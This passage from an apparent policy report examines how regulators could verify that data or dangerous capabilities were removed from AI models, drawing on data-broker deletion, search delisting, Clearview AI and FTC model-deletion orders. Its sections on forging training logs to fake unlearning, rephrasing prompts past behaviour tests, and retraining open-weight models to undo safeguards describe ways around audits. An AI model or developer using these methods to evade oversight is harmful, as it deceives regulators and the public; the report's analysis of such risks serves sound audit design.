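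The state's official database also filled in a zero automatically when a broker left a number out of its registration, so a broker that had received no requests looked the same as one that had failed to report them. A public register of tests on AI models would have to distinguish models that gave no dangerous answers when tested from models that were never tested.

### California's deletion platform

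Under the Delete Act of 2023, a Californian can send a deletion request to every registered data broker at once through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform converts identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and compare the codes, so they can tell whose data to delete only when two codes match.

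Brokers have had to process these deletion requests since 1 August 2026, and must repeat the check every 45 days. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that if a broker obtains a person's data again, it must delete it in the next cycle. A broker that refuses a request because of an exemption must report the refusal and name the legal provision it relied on.

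The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, reports that more than 550,000 residents had signed up by the beginning of October. It also reports that 99 per cent of them had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by 100 or more.

These percentages come from the brokers, which mark each request as deleted, exempt, opted out, record not found or pending. DROP gives the regulator a reliable record of who asked and which brokers replied, but does not let it see the brokers' databases. A broker could also make an honest mistake. If it has only an old phone number for someone who did not enter that number, it will find no match and report that it has no record.

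The regulator already has reason to distrust what brokers report. CalPrivacy's enforcement staff say in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that they have seen brokers give incorrect information when they register. In mid-November 2026, van Kempen and colleagues still described brokers' compliance with DROP as unknown.

Independent audits begin in 2028, and each broker must then undergo one every three years. The regulator could test some deletions sooner because brokers sell their data. An investigator could buy a volunteer's record, wait for the broker to report deleting it, and then try to buy it again. This would catch a broker that was still selling the record, but it would miss a copy kept for the broker's own use.

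The first compulsory audits will come at least 17 months after the start of the deletion duty. The same timetable would be much riskier for a removal mandate, because developers could publish several generations of open-weight models before anyone had audited one.

### Sweden's second check on Google

Sweden's data protection authority went back to check whether Google had obeyed an order to remove some search results. It issued the order in 2017 after auditing how Google handled delisting, according to Europrivacy's *The Swedish Data Protection Authority imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020). It began a second audit in 2018, after complaints that Google had not complied, Ius Laboris (2020) reports.

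The authority found that Google had failed to remove two of the results properly. In one case Google had taken too narrow a view of which web addresses it had to remove, and in the other it had taken too long, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Faces $7.9 Million Swedish Fine for Privacy Violation* (2020). The authority fined Google in March 2020. It also ordered Google to stop telling websites when it delisted their pages, according to IAPP's *Swedish DPA fines Google in RTBF case*. A website that knows about a delisting can move the page to a new address, where it may appear in searches again.

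This order was relatively easy to check because it concerned particular search results, and the people affected could look for them and complain. Even so, more than two years passed between the order and the fine.

Compliance with an order to remove a capability would be harder to check, because nobody would be searching for their own name. The mistake over web addresses probably has an equivalent in AI. A developer could block every phrasing of a dangerous request it had thought of and still leave the knowledge available to someone who asked in another language. A second audit would have to include methods the developer had not tried.

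### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

Suppose a court orders a developer to remove the influence of Ana's invoices from a model, and the developer later hands over weights and says it has complied. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why an expert could not confirm this by examining the weights.

Developers usually train a model on small batches of examples. They average the changes to the weights that the examples in a batch call for, and apply the result:

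new weights = old weights + average change over the batch

Only the average of the changes called for by a batch's examples affects the model, so two different batches can have the same effect. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the three examples in a batch would raise it by 2, 4 and 6. The batch raises the weight by the average, 4. A batch whose examples would raise it by 3, 4 and 5 has the same effect. If Ana's invoice was the example that would raise the weight by 6, the developer could claim to have used the second batch, and the weight would be the same.

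With many weights, the two averages will rarely match exactly, but they can come very close. Larger batches make this easier because their averages vary less. Thudi and colleagues show that the probability of a batch's average differing from the overall average by ε or more is at most

σ² / (b × ε²)

where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the changes for single examples vary. Making the batches ten times larger therefore makes this limit ten times smaller.

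Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched at random for batches that lacked the image but would have had nearly the same effect. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes produced weights within about 0.000001 of the originals.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and it also makes training logs less reliable as evidence. A training log contains copies of the model saved during training and the data used between them. An auditor can repeat a step and check whether it produces the next saved copy, but usually has to accept a small error because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer already has a genuine log, so it would only have to replace the batches that contained the deleted data with others that produce the same copies within that error.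 Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure a developer follows, and that outsiders have to audit whether the developer followed it.

This is a serious problem for erasure, which concerns whether a company used particular data. It matters less for dangerous capabilities, because a regulator can test for them without knowing how a model was trained. The training history would still matter if a law banned training on listed documents. It could also support the result of a test that finds no dangerous capabilities, since a model that was not trained on the main sources is less likely to have knowledge that the testers missed.

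### Recording the training run

Later researchers have questioned how well forging would work against a careful auditor. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compares the errors forging leaves with those from honestly repeating a training step. The forged steps had much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who set a strict enough limit on error could detect them. But the researchers tested only existing forging methods and called for work on others.

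*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues mathematically that a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to be a good substitute for a deleted one. The argument does not cover examples that someone has designed as substitutes, so it is less reassuring about a company with a reason to cheat.

An auditor could also require zero error. The exact replays by Abdullah X suggest that developers can meet this standard if they prepare for it. The basic log records details such as the random seed and step number in 32 bytes for each small batch, so a million batches would need only 32 megabytes. The developer also has to keep an ordered list of the examples and saved copies of the model, which take much more storage.

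Abdullah X used a single chip for each run and kept the hardware and software fixed. The largest models train on thousands of chips, where exact repetition is likely to be much harder. Even an exact match shows only that the declared data and procedure produce these weights, and cannot rule out that the developer once used the deleted data.

Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so an auditor would probably repeat only parts of it. Suppose a log has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 20 of them in ways the auditor would recognise. If the auditor repeats 150 segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the false ones is about 96 per cent. If the developer falsified only one segment, the chance is 15 per cent. Spot checks would therefore work better for a subject that appears throughout the training data, such as virology, than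 for one person's invoice.

The auditor would normally need to see the training data, which developers often treat as a trade secret. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove cryptographically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The system includes defences against two known kinds of forging. It could also be useful when the training data includes hazardous biology papers, since fewer people would need to handle them.

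Thudi and colleagues had already pointed out that verifying the calculation is not enough. A developer could first find a substitute batch and then truthfully prove that it had trained on that batch. They suggest that auditors would also need evidence of where the data came from.

An auditor generally cannot check a definition of removal that depends on a retrained model, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information the developer was supposed to remove. The auditor would not need a retrained model, but would have to specify the information precisely, which is easier for something like a person's age than for "help with biological weapons".

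### What a clean test result means

To check that a dangerous capability has been removed, an auditor would probably rely most on testing the model's behavior. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) concludes that current test sets cannot reliably verify unlearning. Many use artificial data or narrow tasks, and they typically test for known weaknesses, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to methods that attackers discover later.

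Even a well-designed test can only put a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kinds of request it will receive, and get no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on at most about one prompt in 1,000. But a model that failed at that rate would give 10,000 dangerous answers in ten million similar uses. The true number could also be zero, and the testers cannot tell from this test which is right.

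More prompts would lower the limit. If none of them produces a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. To show that a model fails no more than once in ten million uses, the testers would need about 30 million prompts without a failure. They would also have to recognise every dangerous answer. If they overlooked one in five, the limit after 3,000 prompts would rise from 0.1 to about 0.125 per cent.

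The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it does not measure the risk from a determined attacker. Attackers look for prompts that work by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and they reuse the ones that succeed. A trick that appears in none of the 3,000 prompts might succeed every time someone uses it.

A regulator would therefore also need specialists who try to elicit the removed capability from the model. Their results are harder to express as a number. If five virologists try for a month and fail to get useful help, that is evidence of what those five could do in that time, but a better-funded group might still succeed.

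The same arithmetic applies to checking a filtered dataset. Suppose an auditor reads 4,000 random documents, the number that China's standard requires developers to check by hand, and finds nothing hazardous. Up to about 0.075 per cent of the documents could still be hazardous. In a collection of 400 million documents, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, that would be 300,000. The auditor would do better to search the whole collection for particular papers and techniques.

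### What an auditor could inspect

The table compares four kinds of evidence. The entries are inferred from the research above and from the earlier results on filtering and unlearning.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn | What an auditor could miss | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | Whether the declared training data contain listed documents | Undeclared data, paraphrases, and knowledge the model works out from other sources | The dataset and the developer's filter |
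| Training logs | Whether the declared data and procedure lead to these weights | Good forgeries, and dangerous knowledge from permitted data | The log, the data, saved copies of the model and suitable hardware |
| Behaviour tests | How often the model gives dangerous help with similar requests | Rare failures and new methods of attack | The model without its output filters, and experts to grade the answers |
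| Resistance to retraining | How much further training brings the capability back | Attackers with better data or methods | The weights, hazardous text and a secure place to work |

Data records and training logs would be the best evidence under a law that banned training on listed documents. Checking compliance with a law that limited what a model can do would instead require behaviour tests and, for published weights, attempts to restore the capability by retraining the model. Deep Ignorance shows that researchers can make such attempts on small models, but an auditor who succeeded would have created a dangerous model and would need to keep it secure.

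Auditors could improve the check on data by planting test documents, much as researchers entered invented people into apps. Before the developer ran its filter, an auditor would add harmless documents that contained the listed terms, each with a unique made-up phrase. If the auditor added 1,000 and found 20 still in the data after filtering, the filter would be missing about 2 per cent of such documents. After training, the auditor could also prompt the model for the made-up phrases. If the model completed any of them, the developer had probably trained on data it claimed to have removed, but a failure to complete them would prove little, because models do not memorise all their training data.

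Most of this work has to begin before training, because a developer cannot recreate missing records later and an auditor cannot add test documents to a model that already exists. If a law provided only for inspection after release, the auditor could use only behaviour tests and retraining. It would therefore make sense to require records from the first training run the law covers, even if audits started later.

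Auditors would also need legal power to demand the records and the weights. In the EDPB's survey, every controller under formal investigation answered, while some authorities that only asked for information got answers from fewer than one in a hundred controllers.

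## National borders and copies out of reach

A legal power to demand records achieves little if the company that holds them is abroad and ignores the demand. Even a company that cooperates may refuse to apply one country's rules to users in other countries. Google took that position on delisting, and its dispute with the French regulator lasted almost five years.

### France's order for worldwide delisting

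At first, Google delisted links only from the European versions of its search engine, such as google.fr. Someone in Paris could still find them by switching to google.com. On 21 May 2015 the president of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave Google formal notice to delist such links from every version. Google refused. After the deadline, it offered a geoblock, which would hide the links on all versions of the site from users who appeared to be in the requester's home country. The CNIL thought this was not enough, and on 10 March 2016 it fined Google €100,000.

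A geoblock estimates a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Someone in Paris could get round the block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to send their connection through another country. An employer in New York wouldn't need a VPN, because the block would not apply there.

Google asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the fine. Google argued that the right to delisting did not necessarily apply everywhere, that the CNIL was interfering in other countries' affairs, and that worldwide removal restricted free expression too much. Because people in France could open every version of the search engine and all versions drew on the same index, the Conseil d'État treated them as a single operation under French law. But it asked the EU's highest court how far a delisting had to reach.

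The CJEU's *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), decided on 24 September, held that EU law did not require search engines to delist links worldwide. The Court agreed that a link seen outside the EU can have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it, and that EU legislators could therefore require worldwide delisting. But many countries do not recognise a right to delisting, or balance privacy against access to information differently. The GDPR had struck that balance only for the EU, and gave EU authorities no procedure for settling the matter with other countries.

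Google therefore had to delist only within the EU. In principle this meant every member state, which was more than its geoblock would have covered. Google's measures had to prevent users there from reaching the links or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them from doing so. The CJEU also said that EU law did not prohibit worldwide delisting, so a national authority could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards.

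The CNIL tried to use that opening to defend its fine, but the Conseil d'État annulled the fine on 27 March 2020, as Blocman (2020) reports in *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing*. No French statute allowed delisting beyond the EU, and the CNIL had not weighed the two rights before it found Google in breach. So legislators who want a removal mandate to apply abroad would probably have to write that into the statute.

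### Courts that did order worldwide removal

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling an Equustek product and using Equustek's trade secrets to build a rival one. Datalink left the province, ignored several court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In June 2014 a provincial court ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

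In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canadian searches would have done little. Google did not argue that removing the sites would cause it much expense or inconvenience, but it did argue that the order might conflict with foreign law. The majority called this theoretical and said Google could return to court if it found a real conflict. The two dissenting judges objected that the order was in effect permanent, although no court had yet tried Equustek's claims.

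Google instead asked a federal court in California to block the order, and Equustek did not oppose the request. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. The court relied on Section 230, a statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It did not decide whether the order also violated the constitutional right to free speech.

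Google then used that ruling to ask the Canadian court to lift the order. In *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018), the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused because no American law required Google to list Datalink's sites, so Google could obey the order legally. The California ruling meant only that nobody could enforce the order through American courts. Google had in fact complied worldwide since 2014. Datalink kept creating new websites, which the judge took as a sign that the order was hurting its business, though the new sites also show that a determined seller could keep operating.

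*US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017), by the American digital rights group EFF, warns that such orders could lead to "a race to the bottom", in which courts in countries with much weaker protection for speech would also claim the power to edit search results for everyone. British Columbia's appeal court had tried to guard against this by saying that judges should not make an order with effects abroad if there was a realistic possibility that it would offend another country's core values. It saw no such possibility with Datalink, because most countries object to the sale of stolen designs.

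The EU's highest court also allows some worldwide orders. *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, decided on 3 October 2019, concerned a Facebook post that insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. Facebook had blocked the post only in Austria. The Court held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. Such an order could also cover posts with essentially the same message, as long as Facebook could identify them without assessing each one itself.

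That last condition would cause problems with AI models. A hosting site can compare two posts without much judgement, but it would have to test a modified copy of a model to decide whether the copy still has a dangerous capability. The Court did not expect Facebook to make that kind of independent assessment.

### Canada's delisting case

Canada's courts upheld a worldwide order for Equustek, but they have not yet decided whether Canadians have a right to delisting. In June 2017 a person complained to the federal privacy commissioner that a search for their name brought up old articles about a criminal charge. Police had charged them for allegedly not telling a sexual partner about their HIV status. Prosecutors soon halted the case because health officials saw no current risk to the public, but most of the articles did not mention this. The person said they had lost work opportunities and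 been assaulted by a landlord.

Google first disputed the commissioner's authority to investigate. Courts ruled in 2021 and 2023 that the privacy law covers its search engine, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The office then recommended delisting in *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance* (2025), because it found that the harm to the person outweighed the limited public interest in finding the articles by searching the person's name. Google declined because it wanted the courts to decide whether Canadian law contains a right to delisting and, if so, whether that right is compatible with freedom of expression.

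The commissioner cannot issue binding orders, so he has applied to the Federal Court for one, as his office announced on 28 August in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). The court has not yet ruled, more than nine years after the complaint. The recommendation sets no geographical limit, so the judges may also have to decide whether it applies to searches from abroad. *Equustek* gives them some basis for a worldwide order, but that case concerned illegal sales, and an American court would be much more likely to protect the lawful news articles at issue here.

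In the application, the commissioner also wants Google to remove any related text from its AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (2026). Hiding a link would not help the person much if the same search produced a summary of the article.

### Clearview AI

Google has offices and advertisers in Europe, so European regulators can put pressure on it. They have had much less influence over Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its customers, mainly police forces, upload a picture of someone and receive matching images with links to the pages where they appeared.

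Regulators in at least seven countries outside North America ruled against the company:

| Country | Date | Order | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | November 2021 | Stop collecting images and delete those of people in Australia | None |
| Italy | March 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | €20 million |
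| France | October 2022 | Stop collecting and delete | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Austria | May 2023 | Delete the complainant's data | None |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Stop the violations | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

The fines from EU countries total €95.7 million, not counting the further Dutch penalty. Clearview is not known to have paid any of it, and nobody outside the company has shown that it deleted the images. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable because the company had no office or customers in the EU. The Australian regulator gave up pursuing the company in August 2024. In October 2025 noyb, the privacy group behind the complaints about ChatGPT, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, partly because the managers would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe.

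Britain's case shows how long it can take just to settle whether a regulator has authority. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the law could reach a company abroad but held that it did not cover this kind of activity. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors.

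In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that the regulator did have jurisdiction, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that one reason was that Clearview collected images for its clients to use in monitoring people, and the law covers activities related to monitoring even when someone else does the monitoring. Clearview got permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). By then, more than three and a half years after the fine, the tribunals had still not ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law.

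In the United States, where it does business, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. The agreement settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, so one state's law changed the company's conduct more than the European fines did.

An AI developer with no assets or staff in a country could ignore a removal order just as easily, especially if it publishes open-weight models. Google needs local advertisers to make money from French searches, but an open-weight developer can reach users in France without any presence there, because those users can download the weights.

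### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The operator of a hosted model can restrict it by country, as X did with some of Grok's image functions. Under the standard from the CNIL case, measures should at least seriously discourage users. That standard suits delisting because most people who search for a name will not bother with a VPN, but someone looking for help with a pathogen probably would use one.

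A national restriction can also spread much further than intended. In June 2026, an American order against two Anthropic models led the company to switch off the hosted models for every user worldwide, though no court had decided that the order should reach that far.

No government can disable weights that people have already downloaded. The European Commission may request that a provider "recall" a general-purpose model, and the provider could respond by withdrawing its official files and asking users to stop using it. But the provider could not make users comply, or even identify most of them. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99 per cent deleted it, the remaining 100 could each make as many new copies as they liked.

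In March 2023, Meta lost control of the weights of its first LLaMA model. It had offered them only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies continued to circulate. Such copies are harder to suppress than Datalink's websites, because a buyer in the Equustek case had to find a seller who was still in business, while someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing further from whoever published it.

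Many companies also have legitimate reasons to keep their copies. Chinese open-weight models are cheap to run and easy to customise, and many American firms have adopted them. Airbnb and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, have used them in their products.

This means that foreign weights are already part of ordinary American products, though it doesn't show that the models have dangerous capabilities. If Congress passed a removal mandate that covered only American developers, the companies that make these products could keep using foreign models. If Congress also banned the use of foreign models that failed the mandate, it would impose large costs on businesses with no interest in weapons, and anyone planning an attack could still secretly keep a copy.

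### What governments could still control

Access to a large market gives governments some influence over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they put a general-purpose model on its market. It generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, but exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from this requirement. A developer that wants European business customers therefore has a reason to cooperate that Clearview lacked.

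European rules could have more influence abroad with removal than they did with delisting. Google can easily show different results in different countries, so it has no commercial need to apply European rules elsewhere. But a developer that wanted to offer a model trained on filtered data in Europe and an unfiltered one elsewhere would have to train two models. If training is expensive, it might prefer to sell the filtered model everywhere. This is an inference, and it does not hold if the law accepts output filters, which a developer can switch on in individual countries.

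Developers can also withhold a model from a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta, citing uncertainty about regulation, released the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. The licence did nothing to stop someone in Europe from obtaining a copy that another user had uploaded. If a developer of a dangerous model did the same, Europe would lose legitimate use of the model and gain little protection.

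Governments can reach websites that host model files more easily than they can reach an anonymous uploader. A government could order Hugging Face, the largest such site, to take down a model. This would have much the same effect as delisting, because casual users would no longer come across it. A site can recognise an exact copy from its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, even though the model would behave almost identically. Users also routinely compress models or train them further, so there would soon be many versions that the site could identify only by inspecting or testing them. Other copies would remain on foreign sites and file-sharing networks.

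Cloud providers, which rent out computers, are a more promising point of control for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model would require at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. Few people own that much equipment. A law could require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent it and to refuse to run listed models.

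Providers do not normally inspect what their customers run, though, and many customers would object if providers started. Size is also a poor guide to danger over the long term. Qwen3.5, the open-weight model that scored 83.2 per cent on hazardous biology questions, has 35 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Controls on cloud computing would therefore help only until a small model had the same capability as the very large one that came before it.

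All of these measures work better if other governments adopt them too. The Equustek order raised few objections in principle because most countries already had laws against what Datalink was doing. Governments should find it even easier to agree to outlaw helping terrorists build biological weapons. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every country to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments could use the resolution as a starting point for common rules on releasing model weights, although it does not mention AI models.

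Governments would find it much harder to agree on exactly which knowledge to prohibit. A government with a large vaccine industry may want to keep more virology in its models than its neighbours would like. Agreeing on hacking skills would be harder still, because intelligence agencies in many countries use them. The EFF's worry about search results applies even more to models. If one government can make developers remove knowledge from weights used worldwide, others will want the same power over political subjects.

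Something like this already happens without any international order. Chinese rules require chatbots to refuse many political questions, and open-weight models trained under those rules still refuse some of them wherever people download the models. Users abroad can at least reverse this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Someone could also modify a model to undo a weapons safeguard.

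### Harm that crosses borders

Delisting mostly protects people where they live and work. Mario Costeja González gained a good deal from having two links removed in Europe, even if someone in Canada could still find them. The Court could therefore limit the duty to the EU without making it pointless. But a model that helps someone cause an epidemic can harm people in a country that banned it, even if the attacker used it on another continent.

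The case for worldwide rules is stronger for dangerous AI capabilities than for search results. In the CNIL dispute, Google could point to other countries whose citizens had an interest in reading the delisted pages. No country has a comparable interest in letting strangers get help with a pandemic pathogen, although many have an interest in access to related science. A government that demanded removal abroad would also be protecting its own population from physical harm, which is a stronger justification than protecting one person's reputation.

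It also means that a national mandate could achieve less than a national right to delisting. Suppose twenty countries had developers able to produce a dangerous open-weight model, and nineteen of those countries enforced a removal mandate perfectly. An attacker would need only the model from the twentieth. Erasure law doesn't quite have this problem, because Ana Ferreira benefits when the coffee wholesaler deletes her file even if a company in another country keeps one.

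For now, though, only a few countries produce open-weight models near the frontier, and China and the United States matter most. An agreement between those two would cover much of the current risk, so the diplomatic task is smaller than persuading the whole world to recognise a right to delisting. The agreement would have to set conditions for publishing weights, since neither government could retrieve them afterwards. It would also need renewing as training became cheaper and more countries could build such models.

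## Orders to destroy a model, and the penalties for refusing

A regulator that can enforce its orders against a company has a stronger remedy than a fine: it can order the company to destroy a trained model. This is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first issued one in 2019. South Korea's privacy regulator followed in 2025.

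### Why regulators began to order deletion

The FTC used to let companies keep their algorithms even if they had to delete the data behind them. According to the law firm Weil (2021), it let Google keep algorithms trained on the disputed data in a case about children's data on YouTube. But a model still works after its training data are deleted. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that an order covering only the data may therefore fail to deter misconduct or prevent further harm from the model.

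A regulator also can't order a company to delete only the unlawful part of a model. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, compares this to removing one drop of paint from a mural. Most of the FTC's orders avoid the problem by covering any model that a company developed even partly with the data in question, so nobody has to work out how much the data contributed.

The commissioners also wanted to take away what companies had gained. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called on the FTC to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build through unlawful collection" of Americans' faces. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so deletion gave it another way to penalize the breach.

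The legal basis for these orders is less secure than their number suggests. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, traced it to the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that one section of the FTC's statute does not let it make companies give up money they have already gained, a remedy called disgorgement. Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting a model is different from disgorgement and so may survive the ruling, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

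Courts have had little chance to decide whether regulators have the power to order a company to destroy a model, because companies usually agree to these orders in settlements and give up the right to challenge them. A legislature could remove the doubt for dangerous capabilities by writing the power into a statute.

### The American orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. In 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, and there is no public evidence that anyone carried out the order.

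Everalbum's case is much better documented publicly. The company ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts and 90 days to destroy every model developed with app users' biometric data. For each step, the company had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

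Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that obligation ended, it had 30 days to confirm the deletion. This exception is a precedent for letting a developer keep a sealed copy of a model as evidence. FTC staff could demand records, interview employees and pose as customers.

The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's one-year compliance report after a privacy group requested it, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). Otherwise, people would have had to file freedom of information requests to read it.

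The company had renamed itself Paravision by the time its chief executive signed the report on 5 May 2022. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which says that the company sent the required confirmations on time. It names no model, describes no method and mentions no outside inspection. An inspector could have compared the face recognition software that Paravision still sold with the models it was supposed to destroy, but only if someone had kept a copy of those models.

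The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. WW paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy any models developed with data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) observes that the FTC may impose this remedy even when algorithms are not the real issue, so WW may have had little to destroy.

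Amazon kept its models in the 2023 case about Alexa, its voice assistant, though commentators often group the case with these orders. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million, according to the Department of Justice. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required Amazon to delete the data and barred it from using them to create or improve any model afterwards. The order expressly allowed Amazon to use models it had made before the deletion, so it could keep whatever Alexa had already learned from the children's recordings.

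The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the nearest American precedent for ordering a company to destroy a model because of what the model did. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid's face recognition system wrongly flagged thousands of customers as shoplifters or troublemakers, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. In December 2023 the FTC announced that Rite Aid would have to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photos and videos and 60 days to instruct the third parties, according to HIPAA Journal. Its chief executive also had to certify compliance every year.

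By the time of the FTC's order, Rite Aid had not used the system for three years and was already in bankruptcy proceedings. It closed its last stores in 2025. The order also differs from a removal mandate in that the FTC objected to a system that worked badly and had few safeguards, whereas a dangerous capability is a problem because it works well.

### Alipay and the cases since

South Korea's case began with a score that estimated whether Apple customers had enough money to pay for their purchases. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, calculated the score for Apple from data supplied by Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment service. Kakao Pay sent data about all its users three times in 2018 to help build the scoring model, and then every day from June 2019 to May 2024. The daily transfers affected about 40 million people, and most of those who had registered Kakao Pay did not use Apple devices.

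In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined Kakao Pay about $4.2 million and Apple about $1.7 million, and ordered Alipay to destroy a model (PIPC, 2025). IAPP describes these actions as part of a wider campaign by the PIPC, which had already applied South Korea's privacy law to AI training data in a 2021 case.

Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay on 11 June 2026. Kakao Pay's lawyers were then considering an appeal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. The case did not concern Alipay's duty to destroy the model, and there is no known public evidence that Alipay has done so.

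| Order | What the company had to destroy | Deadline | Proof required | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Models developed with app users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statement | The company's own report |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Models developed with children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement | None known |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images and algorithms developed from them | 45 days for the images | Yearly certificate from the chief executive | None known |
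| Alipay (2025) | The scoring model | None announced | None announced | None known |

In a more recent American case, deletion happened without a published order against Clarifai, the face recognition company that held the models. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave it nearly three million users' photos. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting how they handle data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), and it includes no fine.

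Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It did not say how long it had used the models, but it could have been up to twelve years.

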